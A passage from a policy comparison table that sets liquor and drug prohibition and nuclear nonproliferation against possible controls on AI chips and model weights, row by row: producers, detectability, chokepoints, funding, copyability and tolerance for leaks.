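| Number of producers | Often tens of thousands or more | Governments and a few licensed companies | About a dozen companies, nearly all in two countries | A few companies make good ones, but anyone can copy them |
| Detectability | Low for home stills, high for coca fields | Low for a compact centrifuge plant, high for a bomb test | High for a large data center, lower for scattered chips | Very low |
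| Chokepoints | None for liquor, some for synthetic drugs | Export controls cause delay but rarely stop a capable state | Advanced chips, memory and lithography machines | None after release |
| Source of funds | Customers who buy every few days | Mostly governments | Investors and customers now, probably a government under a ban | The original developer pays for training, and users pay to run copies |
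| Copyability | Each batch has to be made | Designs copy easily, but uranium doesn't | Methods and weights copy easily, but chips don't | Free and unlimited |
| Tolerance for leaks | High, since less use means less harm | Low, though the world has survived several failures | Almost none if one superintelligence could be fatal | Depends on the model, but a release is permanent |
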